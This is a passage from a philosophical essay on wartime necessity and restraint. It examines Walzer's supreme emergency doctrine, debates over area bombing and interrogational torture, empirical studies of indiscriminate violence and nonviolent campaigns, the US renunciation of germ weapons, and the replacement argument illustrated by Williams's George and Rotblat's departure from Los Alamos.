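Walzer's argument is weakest on effectiveness. He asks the reader to suppose that without area bombing the chance of defeating Germany would have been radically lower, and he declines to estimate by how much. He adds that the more certain a German victory looked, the more justifiable the bombing was. But desperation only raises the stakes without making an inaccurate bomber force more likely to change the outcome, and the accuracy figures he cites give reason to doubt that it could.

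Walzer is unsure whether a danger to a single nation would be enough to justify killing innocent people. An individual may not kill them to save himself, and Walzer admits that he can't fully explain why a political community should have more latitude. He is inclined to think it does, because leaders may sacrifice themselves for a moral rule but not their fellow citizens. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, proposes a stricter test that would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent something like the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. The loss of political independence alone would not qualify.

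### Bishop Bell's objection

On 9 February 1944 George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, challenged the bombing policy in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1944). Bell had publicly opposed the Nazis since 1933. He accepted that attacks on factories would kill some civilians, but argued that destroying a whole town because parts of it contained military targets left no fair balance between means and end. He cited a German figure of 28,000 dead in Hamburg, which he called very conservative, and pointed out that the city had been a centre of opposition to Hitler.

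Bell said that Hitler was a barbarian and that no decent person on the Allied side would "make him our pattern". He noted that in 1940 the British press had called German bombing from a great height "indiscriminate", and that British crews were now bombing through thick cloud. He said that defending inhumane methods as expedient "smacks of the Nazi philosophy that Might is Right".

He also thought the government was speculating when it claimed that bombing would save British lives and break German morale. Swedish newspapers were reporting that it made Germans more determined. He suggested a milder means that the government had neglected, which was to offer Hitler's German opponents some hope for their country after the war. He dated the first major area raid, on Lübeck, to the spring of 1942. If he was right, the campaign had barely begun by the time Walzer thinks it stopped being justified.

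Viscount Cranborne, replying for the government, argued that cities such as Berlin were military targets in a total war, that raids had cut Krupp's output of heavy guns by 75 per cent, and that the attacks kept up to 80 per cent of Germany's fighter planes away from the Russian front. He asked Bell to think of the Poles, Russians and others whom the Germans were starving and torturing, and said that only a rapid and complete victory could save them. He did not say that Britain could do whatever Germany did.

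This was a serious argument, because innocent people would also have died during a delay. But Cranborne's figures showed mainly that the raids were useful. He asserted that no other method could have achieved the same results, but didn't explain why more precise attacks on factories and transport could not have done so by 1944, when navigation had improved. Lord Lang, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, accepted that some civilian deaths were unavoidable, but he warned against gloating over them. He said that success in a contest of ruthlessness with "our enemy at his worst" would be more dishonourable than defeat.

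Bell withdrew his motion. According to Warner's *George Bell rose above national interests* (2023), cartoonists ridiculed him, and he never received the higher office many had expected.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

Critics of supreme emergency object that the government wanting to break the rule also decides whether the emergency exists. Churchill used the phrase in 1939, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, defended the occupation of neutral Belgium and Luxembourg by telling parliament that "necessity knows no law". The International Law Commission calls this perhaps the classic abuse of the plea of necessity.

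Courts reduce the problem by taking the decision away from the person who acted. The International Court of Justice has held that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity. Under the Model Penal Code, a judge or jury decides which harm was the lesser, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022). But a wartime cabinet decides without a judge, and may never face one if it wins the war.

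The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, whether our enemies could invoke the doctrine too. In early 1945, German officials could have said that the advancing Soviet armies threatened to destroy their nation. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* avoids this result by including among Walzer's conditions that the state be a victim of aggression. That condition concerns who started the war, not which methods the enemy uses. An aggressor can also easily claim to meet it, as Hitler did in September 1939 when he told the Reichstag that German troops were only returning Polish fire.

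Defenders of the doctrine can reply that governments also lie about self-defence, and nobody abolishes self-defence for that reason. But the comparison holds only in part, because someone who defends himself uses force against the person he takes to be his attacker, while a government that claims a supreme emergency kills people it knows are not attacking anyone. The doctrine therefore needs stronger safeguards, such as a written statement of the alternatives the government considered, a review by people who did not propose the act, and a date on which the permission ends. Reviewers in July 1942, for example, would have had Churchill's own minute to consider.

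### How bad the alternative must be

Supreme emergency is an example of *threshold deontology*, the view that one may not wrong people to get better results unless doing so would prevent harm above some high threshold. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in "Torture and the Balance of Evils" (1989). He would not torture an innocent person to save two others, but he thinks it plainly false that one should let a terrorist's nuclear bomb destroy a city rather than torture an innocent person. Moore compares the moral rule to a dam, which holds back water until it rises above the top.

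Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, objected in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official who could save 999 people by torturing one innocent person must let them die. If one more person then enters the danger zone, the torture becomes permissible. It is hard to see how the victim's claim could outweigh 999 deaths but not 1,000.

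Moore replies that many real distinctions have vague edges. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but there are still heaps. This answers the demand for an exact number but does not explain why the threshold should be in the thousands rather than the dozens or millions.

A better reply treats a person's claim not to be killed as a strong reason that can be outweighed. Suppose each innocent death that someone causes counts *k* times as much as a death he fails to prevent. He may then kill *V* innocent people to save *S* others only if *S* is greater than *kV*. If *k* is 1,000, the reasons for and against killing one person to save about 1,000 others are almost equal, so it is no longer strange that one more life can determine whether the killing is permitted.

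The weight also solves a problem with a fixed threshold. Under a rule that only results matter once 1,000 lives are in danger, an official could kill 1,199 innocent people to save 1,200. With a weight of 1,000, he could kill one at most. The weight is easy to apply when outcomes are uncertain, because *S* becomes the expected number of lives saved. In the rocket example, before anyone thought of the shelters, the raid would have saved 90 people on average and killed 40. Even a weight of 3 would have ruled it out, since 3 × 40 = 120, which is more than 90.

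Choosing *k* is still a matter of judgment, so Alexander's objection keeps some force. But people who reject every threshold and every weight must either torture one innocent person to save two or refuse to do so even to save a city, and both are worse than having to choose *k*.

### The Israeli interrogation judgment

Moore's article responded to an Israeli commission that had approved "a moderate measure of physical pressure" in interrogating suspected terrorists, partly on the ground of necessity. Interrogators from Israel's General Security Service shook prisoners violently, kept them awake, and tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads. On 6 September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court, in a judgment by its president, Aharon Barak, ruled that the service had no authority to use these methods.

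The court accepted that an interrogator who used force to find a bomb before it exploded might be able to plead necessity at a later criminal trial. Even a bomb set to go off in several weeks could count, provided that the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. But the court held that the defence concerns one person's improvised response to an unforeseen event, so it could not give the government a general power to use force or to write rules for doing so. Only parliament could try to create such a power, within constitutional limits.

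Barak acknowledged that the ruling would make the fight against terrorism harder. He wrote that a democracy is not free to use every method its enemies use, and that it must often fight "with one hand tied behind its back". He thought a democracy still had the advantage, because the rule of law and individual liberty are part of its security. This comes close to answering Control directly, because Barak treats a gentler policy at home as a reason for gentler methods.

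There is a good practical reason not to authorise force in advance. An agency allowed to use force will train people in it, and exceptional cases will tend to become routine. An interrogator who may go to prison has a strong reason to be sure before he acts, but only if the risk is real. The court allowed the attorney general to set guidelines on when he would not prosecute, and in 2017 and 2018 it declined to order prosecutions in two cases where the authorities had accepted a necessity claim. If interrogators can predict that nobody will charge them, a defence after the fact has much the same effect as permission beforehand.

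### Dirty hands

The supreme emergency exemption appears to make just war theory contradict itself because, as Colaner points out, the theory then holds both that armies may never target civilians and that they sometimes may. Walzer answers that an emergency overrides the victims' rights without cancelling them, so a leader can do what he ought to do and still wrong people. He had set out this idea, known as *dirty hands*, in his 1973 article "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands".

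In Walzer's main example, a politician wins an election by promising to end a colonial war. When he travels to the colony's capital to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within 24 hours. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He gives the order, although he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks he may be right to give it, because refusing would fail the people in the buildings, but that he is guilty all the same. Walzer also thinks we should want him to know he is guilty, because a politician who felt no guilt would be more dangerous.

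The German sociologist Max Weber described a similar conflict in his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919). He distinguished an *ethic of conviction*, which means doing what is right in itself and leaving the results to God, from an *ethic of responsibility*, which means answering for the foreseeable results of one's actions. Weber thought that politicians need an ethic of responsibility because politics depends on force, but he didn't think it gave them a clean conscience. He said that no ethical theory can establish when a good end justifies a dangerous means, and that anyone who uses violence puts his own soul at risk.

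In "Politics and Moral Character" (1978), the British philosopher Bernard Williams focused on what kind of people should hold power. He argued that even when a politician is right to do something disagreeable, its victims may have a justified complaint, and the politician should feel its force. He also argued that only people who are reluctant to do such things when they are necessary are likely to refuse when they are not. A politician who sees no moral loss in any justified act will stop looking for alternatives.

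In "There Is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands" (1996), the Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen argued that a leader who chooses the lesser evil has done what he ought to do, and so has done no wrong. A decent leader will feel terrible about ordering torture, but feeling guilty does not make him guilty. This view is simpler than Walzer's and avoids saying that someone ought to do what he ought not to do. But it has trouble explaining why the prisoner deserves more than sympathy, particularly if he turns out to be the wrong man.

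### What the leader owes afterwards

Suppose the politician finds the bombs but the prisoner is crippled for life. In Nielsen's view, the politician deserves neither blame nor punishment, although compensating the prisoner might still be a good use of public money. In Williams's view, the politician must at least acknowledge the prisoner's complaint. Weber would have the politician accept responsibility for the results without blaming the world or other people's stupidity, but he names no penalty.

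Walzer wants more than private anguish, which does a politician little harm and which nobody else can verify. He admires the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution for a killing they believe was justified. He concedes that states seldom punish officials for wrongs committed on the state's behalf.

It seems unfair to punish someone for doing what he ought to have done, and the prospect of punishment might deter the next leader from acting in a real emergency. But if a leader claims that hundreds of lives are at stake and would not risk his career to save them, people have reason to doubt the claim. A court could also convict him and impose a light sentence, or none, which would record the wrong without treating him like an ordinary torturer.

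The case for compensation doesn't depend on guilt. Under article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles, a successful plea of necessity leaves open whether the state must pay for the loss it caused. The commission explains that a state might otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state. Likewise, a defence under the Model Penal Code does not stop the victim from suing. The same reasoning covers the residents of a bombed apartment block, whose relatives should not have to bear the loss for the sake of everyone else's safety. Once the emergency ends, the original duty applies again in full.

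Compensation and punishment both depend on disclosure, because people can't claim for an injury if they don't know who caused it. Secrecy may be justified while the danger lasts, but a government that never discloses the act is asking the public to trust that the act was necessary.

Britain did little after the war to acknowledge that its bombing had been wrong. Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command, received no peerage when other leading commanders did, and his crews got no campaign medal of their own. Walzer finds this a poor way to acknowledge a wrong, since Harris had carried out a policy that Churchill approved. He thinks Churchill should have praised the airmen's courage and said publicly that the country could take no pride in what they had done, but Churchill never did.

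## Whether harsh methods win, and what restraint costs

A government that pleads necessity has to show, among other things, that its method is likely to work. If bombing villages leads more villagers to join the enemy, the plea fails however grave the danger, and there is no need to argue about thresholds or dirty hands. People who call for restraint must justify it too. If the harsh method would have saved lives, some people will die because their own side refused to use it, and they may be as innocent as anyone the method would have killed.

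Evidence that a harsh method succeeded does not account for the victims' claims. It also can't show that the method was necessary unless it comes from a comparison with the best milder one, and most researchers can only compare places or wars where someone used the method with those where no one did.

### Who attacks civilians, and what they gain

In *Targeting Civilians in War*, the political scientist Alexander Downes found two main reasons states attack civilians. Some do it when a war is going badly and they hope to make the enemy government give up. Others want to annex territory and see its inhabitants as a threat to remove. Democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when they were desperate. In his article *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes adds that states in long wars of attrition also hope to save lives on their own side.

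These motives make it hard to judge the method by who won. A desperate state is more likely than most to lose, even if attacking civilians helps it a little. A conqueror who drives out a weak neighbour's population would probably have won anyway. So Cochran and Downes (2010), in *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?*, treat the two kinds of attack separately in their study of wars between states from 1816 to 2003. A single success rate for both would mostly reflect the mix of desperate and strong attackers.

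The evidence on rebels and terrorists favours restraint more clearly. Abrahms (2012) compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups and found that campaigns against civilian targets won significantly fewer concessions than campaigns against military ones. He argues that governments infer a group's aims from its methods, so a government whose civilians are attacked concludes that the group wants to destroy the country and that a concession would not satisfy it. Abrahms controlled for differences in tactics, but weak groups may attack civilians because they can't reach soldiers, and weak groups win fewer concessions whatever they attack.

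Rebels who spare civilians can also gain allies. *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) argues that since the Cold War such groups have used humanitarian law to seek diplomatic support from Western governments and international organisations. This works best when the government they are fighting commits atrocities, because outsiders can then see the contrast. A rebel group that matched those atrocities would lose this advantage.

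### Shells in Chechnya and bombs in Vietnam

Armies usually attack villages where rebels are already strong, so high rebel activity after an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it. Two studies avoid this problem by examining attacks that hit villages almost at random, and they reached opposite results.

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near settlements in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Most of the shells came from a base at Shali, whose gunners had a doctrine of firing at random times without evidence of enemy movement. The rest came from Khankala, where soldiers usually fired by accident or while drunk. Of the 147 settlements within range, the Russians hit 73 at least once. For each strike, Lyall paired the shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, matching them on factors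 including population, poverty, terrain and recent rebel attacks. He then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The shelled villages therefore had about half an attack fewer, on average, than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 24 per cent. Lyall also checked whether the rebels had moved to neighbouring villages and found no sign that they had.

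The political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that this kind of artillery fire is truly random. Lyall has a partial answer, since the villages' features predicted the strikes barely better than chance. But he couldn't match villages on information the gunners had and never recorded.

Even if Lyall's estimate is right, it doesn't support a Russian officer's plea of necessity. Lyall calculates that the strikes prevented about 81 attacks and so saved about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, but they killed at least 265 people. His highest estimate is 120 soldiers saved, still fewer than half the number killed. The Russians might have gained more after the 90 days, but they would have needed to gain far more to meet the condition of proportion. Lyall calls such shelling morally abhorrent, and says he couldn't compare it with a gentler strategy because the Russian army didn't try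 one.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) studied American bombing in South Vietnam. From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a computer turned the answers into a grade that planners used in choosing where to bomb. Because the computer rounded its intermediate scores, a hamlet with 4.49 on one component could get a worse grade, and so be more likely to be bombed, than an almost identical hamlet with 4.51. During a trial period when the grades were not circulated, hamlets on either side of the rounding threshold had similar outcomes, which suggests that bombing caused the differences that appeared once planners used the grades.

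The bombing made things worse for the Americans. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a squad of communist Viet Cong guerrillas by 27 percentage points, when the sample average was 38 per cent. The probability of a Viet Cong attack rose by 9 points. The bombing also hurt the government that the Americans were trying to strengthen. The probability that local officials collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16. These figures describe hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly worse grade. They are weak evidence about raids on a headquarters that intelligence officers had already located.

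Dell and Querubin also compared the US Army's heavy use of firepower in its region with the milder strategy of the Marines next door, who placed small units in villages, worked with local police and built schools and clinics. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. The two services differed in other ways, so strategy may not explain the whole gap. Still, showing that harsh methods are necessary requires comparing them with milder ones, and this study comes closer to doing that than the Chechen study does.

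### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that Lyall followed each village for only 90 days, and anger may take longer to produce recruits. But Dell and Querubin found that security in the bombed hamlets had already worsened by the next quarter, so the length of Lyall's study can't be the whole explanation.

Another is the amount of force. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes how the political scientist Yuri Zhukov studied some 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and then data from 71 other countries. He concluded that governments do worst when they use some repression but not enough, because they enrage people without disabling the rebels. This fits Chechnya, which Russian forces had already devastated. It fits Vietnam badly, because the United States lost there despite dropping about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident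 of the South, and few governments will ever be able to use more force than that.

The rebels' position seems a better explanation. Chechen groups organised village by village and depended on their neighbours. They had more than 10,000 active fighters at the start of the war, but between 500 and 750 by 2005. Villagers who blamed them for drawing Russian fire could press them to stop. North Vietnam backed the Viet Cong, and many Vietnamese saw the Americans as successors to the French colonisers, so villagers who hated the bombing had a strong movement to join.

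This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two wars that differed in many ways. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* observes that scholars still lack a theory of how indiscriminate violence can coerce people more than it antagonises them. Nobody can therefore say in advance, with much confidence, which kind of war a government is in, which is a reason against using harsh methods.

### The CIA's interrogations

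After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 men in secret prisons. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including near-drowning, days without sleep and being slammed against walls. In December 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the summary of a study based on more than six million pages of the agency's records. The study's first finding was that these techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence or cooperation.

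The committee's staff checked the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often. In some, the committee found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner said under the techniques. In others, the information had come from another source, or from the same prisoner before the rough treatment began. Seven of the 39 men produced no intelligence. Abu Zubaydah, the first prisoner in the programme, identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September attacks while FBI agents were questioning him in the ordinary way. The CIA later left him alone in a cell for 47 days without questioning him, and then waterboarded him at least 83 times. Those 47 days are hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no time for gentler methods.

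The CIA admitted serious failings in how it ran the programme but rejected the committee's main conclusion. It said that men who had undergone the techniques gave information that helped to stop plots and catch terrorists. For example, it said that Ammar al-Baluchi, after such an interrogation, was the first to reveal that a man called Abu Ahmad carried messages for Osama bin Laden. The committee replied that the agency had other information about Abu Ahmad, and that its most accurate account of him came from a prisoner named Hassan Ghul before anyone used the techniques on him. The CIA took no position on whether it could have got the same intelligence by other means, which its director, John Brennan, called unknowable.

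The committee's Democratic staff wrote the study without interviewing the interrogators, and most of the Republican members rejected it. A prisoner might also talk early because he fears what will happen if he doesn't, so the order of events is an imperfect test of whether harsh treatment worked. But the agency's defence has a worse problem, because the agency used its harshest treatment on the men it thought knew most, and they were likely to yield the most intelligence under any kind of questioning.

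Brennan's answer defeats a plea of necessity, because an agency that can't know whether gentler questioning would have worked has not shown that force was a last resort. False answers can also do harm. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, told interrogators there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. American officials cited his claim in making the case for invading Iraq. He later said he had invented it to escape mistreatment.

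### Campaigns without weapons

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known case for restraint in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

They attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members and the average violent one about 50,000, because many more people will join a march than a guerrilla band. A large crowd is also likely to contain friends and relatives of the people ordered to disperse it. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers refused to fire on the crowds protecting a group of mutinous officers in Manila, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days.

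People choose their methods partly according to their chances of success, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose there are 100 campaigns against weak governments, of which 70 per cent succeed whatever methods they use, and 100 against strong governments, of which 10 per cent succeed. Suppose also that 70 of the campaigns against weak governments are nonviolent, but only 30 of those against strong ones. Then 49 + 3 = 52 of the 100 nonviolent campaigns succeed, and 21 + 7 = 28 of the 100 violent ones. These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though the choice of method has no effect on success in this example.

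Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for how democratic, powerful and repressive each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often. But outsiders can't easily measure how close a government is to collapse, while its opponents may sense it and choose their methods accordingly. Some movements also take up arms only after peaceful protest has failed, as the African National Congress did in 1961, which leaves violent campaigns with the hardest cases.

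Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since the book appeared. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that they had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010. Recent movements have been smaller at their peak and have relied heavily on street demonstrations, and governments have learned how to divide and outlast them. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to 8 per cent, so these figures give a discouraged movement no reason to expect better results from violence.

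### The germ weapons that one side gave up

The history of biological weapons is an unusually clear test of unilateral restraint, because one side gave them up entirely while the other secretly cheated on a huge scale.

The United States had been developing germ weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would renounce them, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for a treaty or ask the Soviet Union to do anything in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stockpile.

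Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons in 1969 were mostly practical. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to the administration that they could become a cheap way for poorer countries to kill on a vast scale, so American research was developing a weapon that would mainly help others. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and according to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private that he would use them on anyone who attacked Americans with germs.

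The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian biotechnology organisation, to work alongside the military laboratories. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American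 intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the deception undid some of the good of Nixon's announcement.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has a biological weapons programme.

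The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention did the United States little harm. There is no evidence that the Soviet Union ever used its biological weapons against the United States or its allies, and the programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. Nor is there evidence that the weapons won the Soviet Union any concession, since a secret arsenal can't frighten an opponent who doesn't know about it. An American arsenal would not have protected anyone from smallpox. Protection requires vaccines, masks and early detection, all of which the convention allows.

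Yet the breach did put Americans in danger. For more than a decade, their government underestimated a threat it could have prepared for, at a time when routine smallpox vaccination had ended. If a major war had broken out, the harm might have been enormous. The breach also damaged confidence in the treaty, and it left thousands of Russian weapons scientists short of money in the 1990s, when other governments might have hired them. American restraint also relied on threatening third parties. Nixon could give up germ weapons because he was prepared to threaten the people of Soviet cities with nuclear weapons.

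### Methods that favour the side that is right

American restraint depended on having another weapon in reserve. In 2017 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a different reason for restraint, that some methods help the side that deserves to win. His Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* was a reply to the journalist Tim Harford, who had written that people are largely impervious to facts.

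Alexander calls violence and rhetoric *symmetric* weapons because they work equally well for whoever uses them. The side with more soldiers or better speechwriters is no more likely to be right. Logical debate is *asymmetric*. In a passage that LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes, he describes it as "stronger in the hands of the good guys", at least in ideal conditions, which he admits may never occur. It is easier to argue well for something true because the evidence is there to find. Controlled experiments and fair trials are arguably asymmetric too.

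This helps with the earlier problem that both sides in a conflict will claim to be the better one. An asymmetric method does some good even when both sides use it, and neither side has to know beforehand which is right.

But the advantage that honest argument gives the side that is right may be too weak. Suppose that among 100 undecided voters, honest argument moves three to the side that is right, while a well-made lie moves ten to whichever side tells it. If both sides argue honestly, the right side gains three votes. If both also lie, the lies cancel and it still gains three, or fewer if voters stop trusting arguments. If only the wrong side lies, the right side loses a net seven. An honest party that expects its opponent to lie about it therefore has a strong reason to lie too.

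Alexander had addressed this temptation in a 2014 essay, "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization". A critic had told him that people who care about their cause should be willing to lie to win, and that playing fair against unfair opponents only helps those opponents. Alexander answered that the same reasoning would justify violence. Catholics and Protestants once killed one another for what each side thought was the most important cause, and both did much better after they agreed to stop. He thought such truces spread because people want to join communities that treat their members decently. Fair players may lose particular fights, but they gain allies and don't waste their strength fighting one another.

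This explains well why people inside such a community should keep its rules, but it gives them much less guidance about an outsider who doesn't want to join and is strong enough to destroy them. Denmark was a decent, law-abiding democracy in 1940, and the German army occupied it in a few hours. The Danes recovered their institutions in 1945 because Allied armies had defeated Germany, largely with symmetric weapons. There may also have been fair-minded communities that nobody remembers because a ruthless neighbour wiped them out. Alexander can rightly reply that a community may defend itself by force without lying to its own members or massacring the enemy's children. But the attractions of fair play can't settle how far its defenders may go, which depends on necessity and liability.

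### Conditions that favoured restraint

Restraint sacrificed the least where another method could achieve the same result. Nixon had nuclear weapons to rely on, and ordinary questioning was enough to get at least the most important information Abu Zubaydah revealed. Restraint was an advantage where victory depended on people who could still choose a side. Vietnamese villagers knew where the guerrillas were and could decide whether to tell anyone, and Marcos needed soldiers who were willing to shoot. Publicity also helped, because foreign governments can reward rebels for sparing civilians only if they can see that the other side does not.

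These conditions were largely missing in Chechnya. The Russian army faced scattered rebels who had few places to turn for support, needed little help from the villagers it shelled, and met only weak public opposition at home. A government in that position may lose some soldiers by holding back, and if it should hold back anyway, that is because shelling harms the villagers.

It also matters whether a side that holds back can later reverse that decision. The United States could have rebuilt its germ arsenal within a few years if the Soviet one had proved to be an advantage. Denmark had no such chance in 1940, and it regained its freedom only because other countries were still fighting.

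## Whether it is better to do the thing oneself than leave it to someone worse

An arms dealer who turns down a dictator's order may later hear that a rival has filled it and added land mines. He might conclude that he should have taken the order himself. The *replacement argument* is that doing such a thing is justified if someone worse would otherwise do it.

1. *Inevitability*: someone will do the harmful thing whether or not I take part.
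2. *Worse hands*: whoever does it in my place will do it more harmfully than I would.
3. *No acceleration*: my taking part will not make the harm likelier or bring it sooner.
4. So I may take part, and perhaps I should.

People who use this argument most often leave out the premise about acceleration, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose that if a careful company stays out of a dangerous technology, there is an 80 per cent chance that careless companies will build it, and a 20 per cent chance that their version will cause a disaster. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent. If the careful company joins in, the technology is certain to arrive, but the company's influence cuts the chance of disaster to 18 per cent. The company is safer than its rivals and was right that they would probably have gone ahead, but by joining in it has raised the total risk from 16 to 18 per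 cent.

### George and the keener chemist

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will exist whatever George does, and that if he refuses, it will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research faster. He wants George to have the job partly to prevent that.

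Williams has arranged the story so that all three premises hold. There is only one vacancy, so if George took it he would keep the keener man out and the research would go more slowly. A utilitarian has to say that George should accept, and Williams thinks a utilitarian must also find this obvious. He suggests that many other people would wonder whether it could be the right answer at all.

Williams traces the utilitarian answer to *negative responsibility*, the view that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He thinks each person is specially responsible for his own actions, and connects this with *integrity*, meaning that a person's actions should come from the commitments he takes seriously. Opposition to chemical weapons is one of George's commitments. If he must set it aside whenever another chemist's zeal changes the utilitarian calculation,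 other people's projects determine what he does with his life.

In a companion example, a botanist named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams allows that accepting may be right here, but denies that it is obviously so. Accepting would certainly save nineteen people, and the prisoners are begging Jim to do it. George can expect only to slow a weapons programme somewhat, and none of the people the weapons might kill have asked him to help build them.

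Integrity helps explain why George may refuse the job, but it is less help in explaining what he can say to the people who suffer if he does. Williams accepts that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the massacre. If the keener chemist worked faster than George would have and this led to a gas attack, the victims' relatives could say much the same to George.

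### What else follows from taking the job

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover judged such cases by their consequences in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people claim to make no difference far too readily. A hired killer, for example, can usually say that someone else would have taken the contract.

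Glover's test is to compare all the consequences of taking the job with all the consequences of refusing it. A weapons scientist may be right that the research will go on without him, but that is only one of the things to compare. If he refuses, he can look for useful work that his rivals for the post might never have chosen. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may come to think more highly of weapons research, and he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. He may plan to do the job slowly, as George's friend seems to hope, but then he must deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubts that most people can confine a habit of lying to one part of their lives.

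When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Glover calls self-reinforcing processes like this *spirals*, and thinks people underrate their own part in them because nobody can tell where a spiral starts.

Glover also rejects the idea that a contribution too small to notice counts for nothing. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who brings a dangerous technology forward by an hour can't excuse himself by saying that nobody will notice.

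Glover admits that his test will sometimes favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good inside the laboratory than outside it. A person who still refuses may be following what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way, but he thinks they can value their own moral purity too highly when other people suffer for it. He would not think well of Jim's explanation if Jim said he had let nineteen people die to preserve his integrity.

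### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared what someone worse would do, and he left when that reason no longer applied. He told the story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes a passage in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat to retaliate with it, could stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on Germany.

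Rotblat, a Pole who had been working in Liverpool, followed his mentor James Chadwick to Los Alamos in 1944. He was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to keep the Russians in check, but he stayed. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided to leave when Chadwick told him that American intelligence officers in Strasbourg had discovered late that year that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. An interview record at Digital Commonwealth gives a slightly different reason, that he realised the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. On either account, he no longer needed to deter a German bomb.

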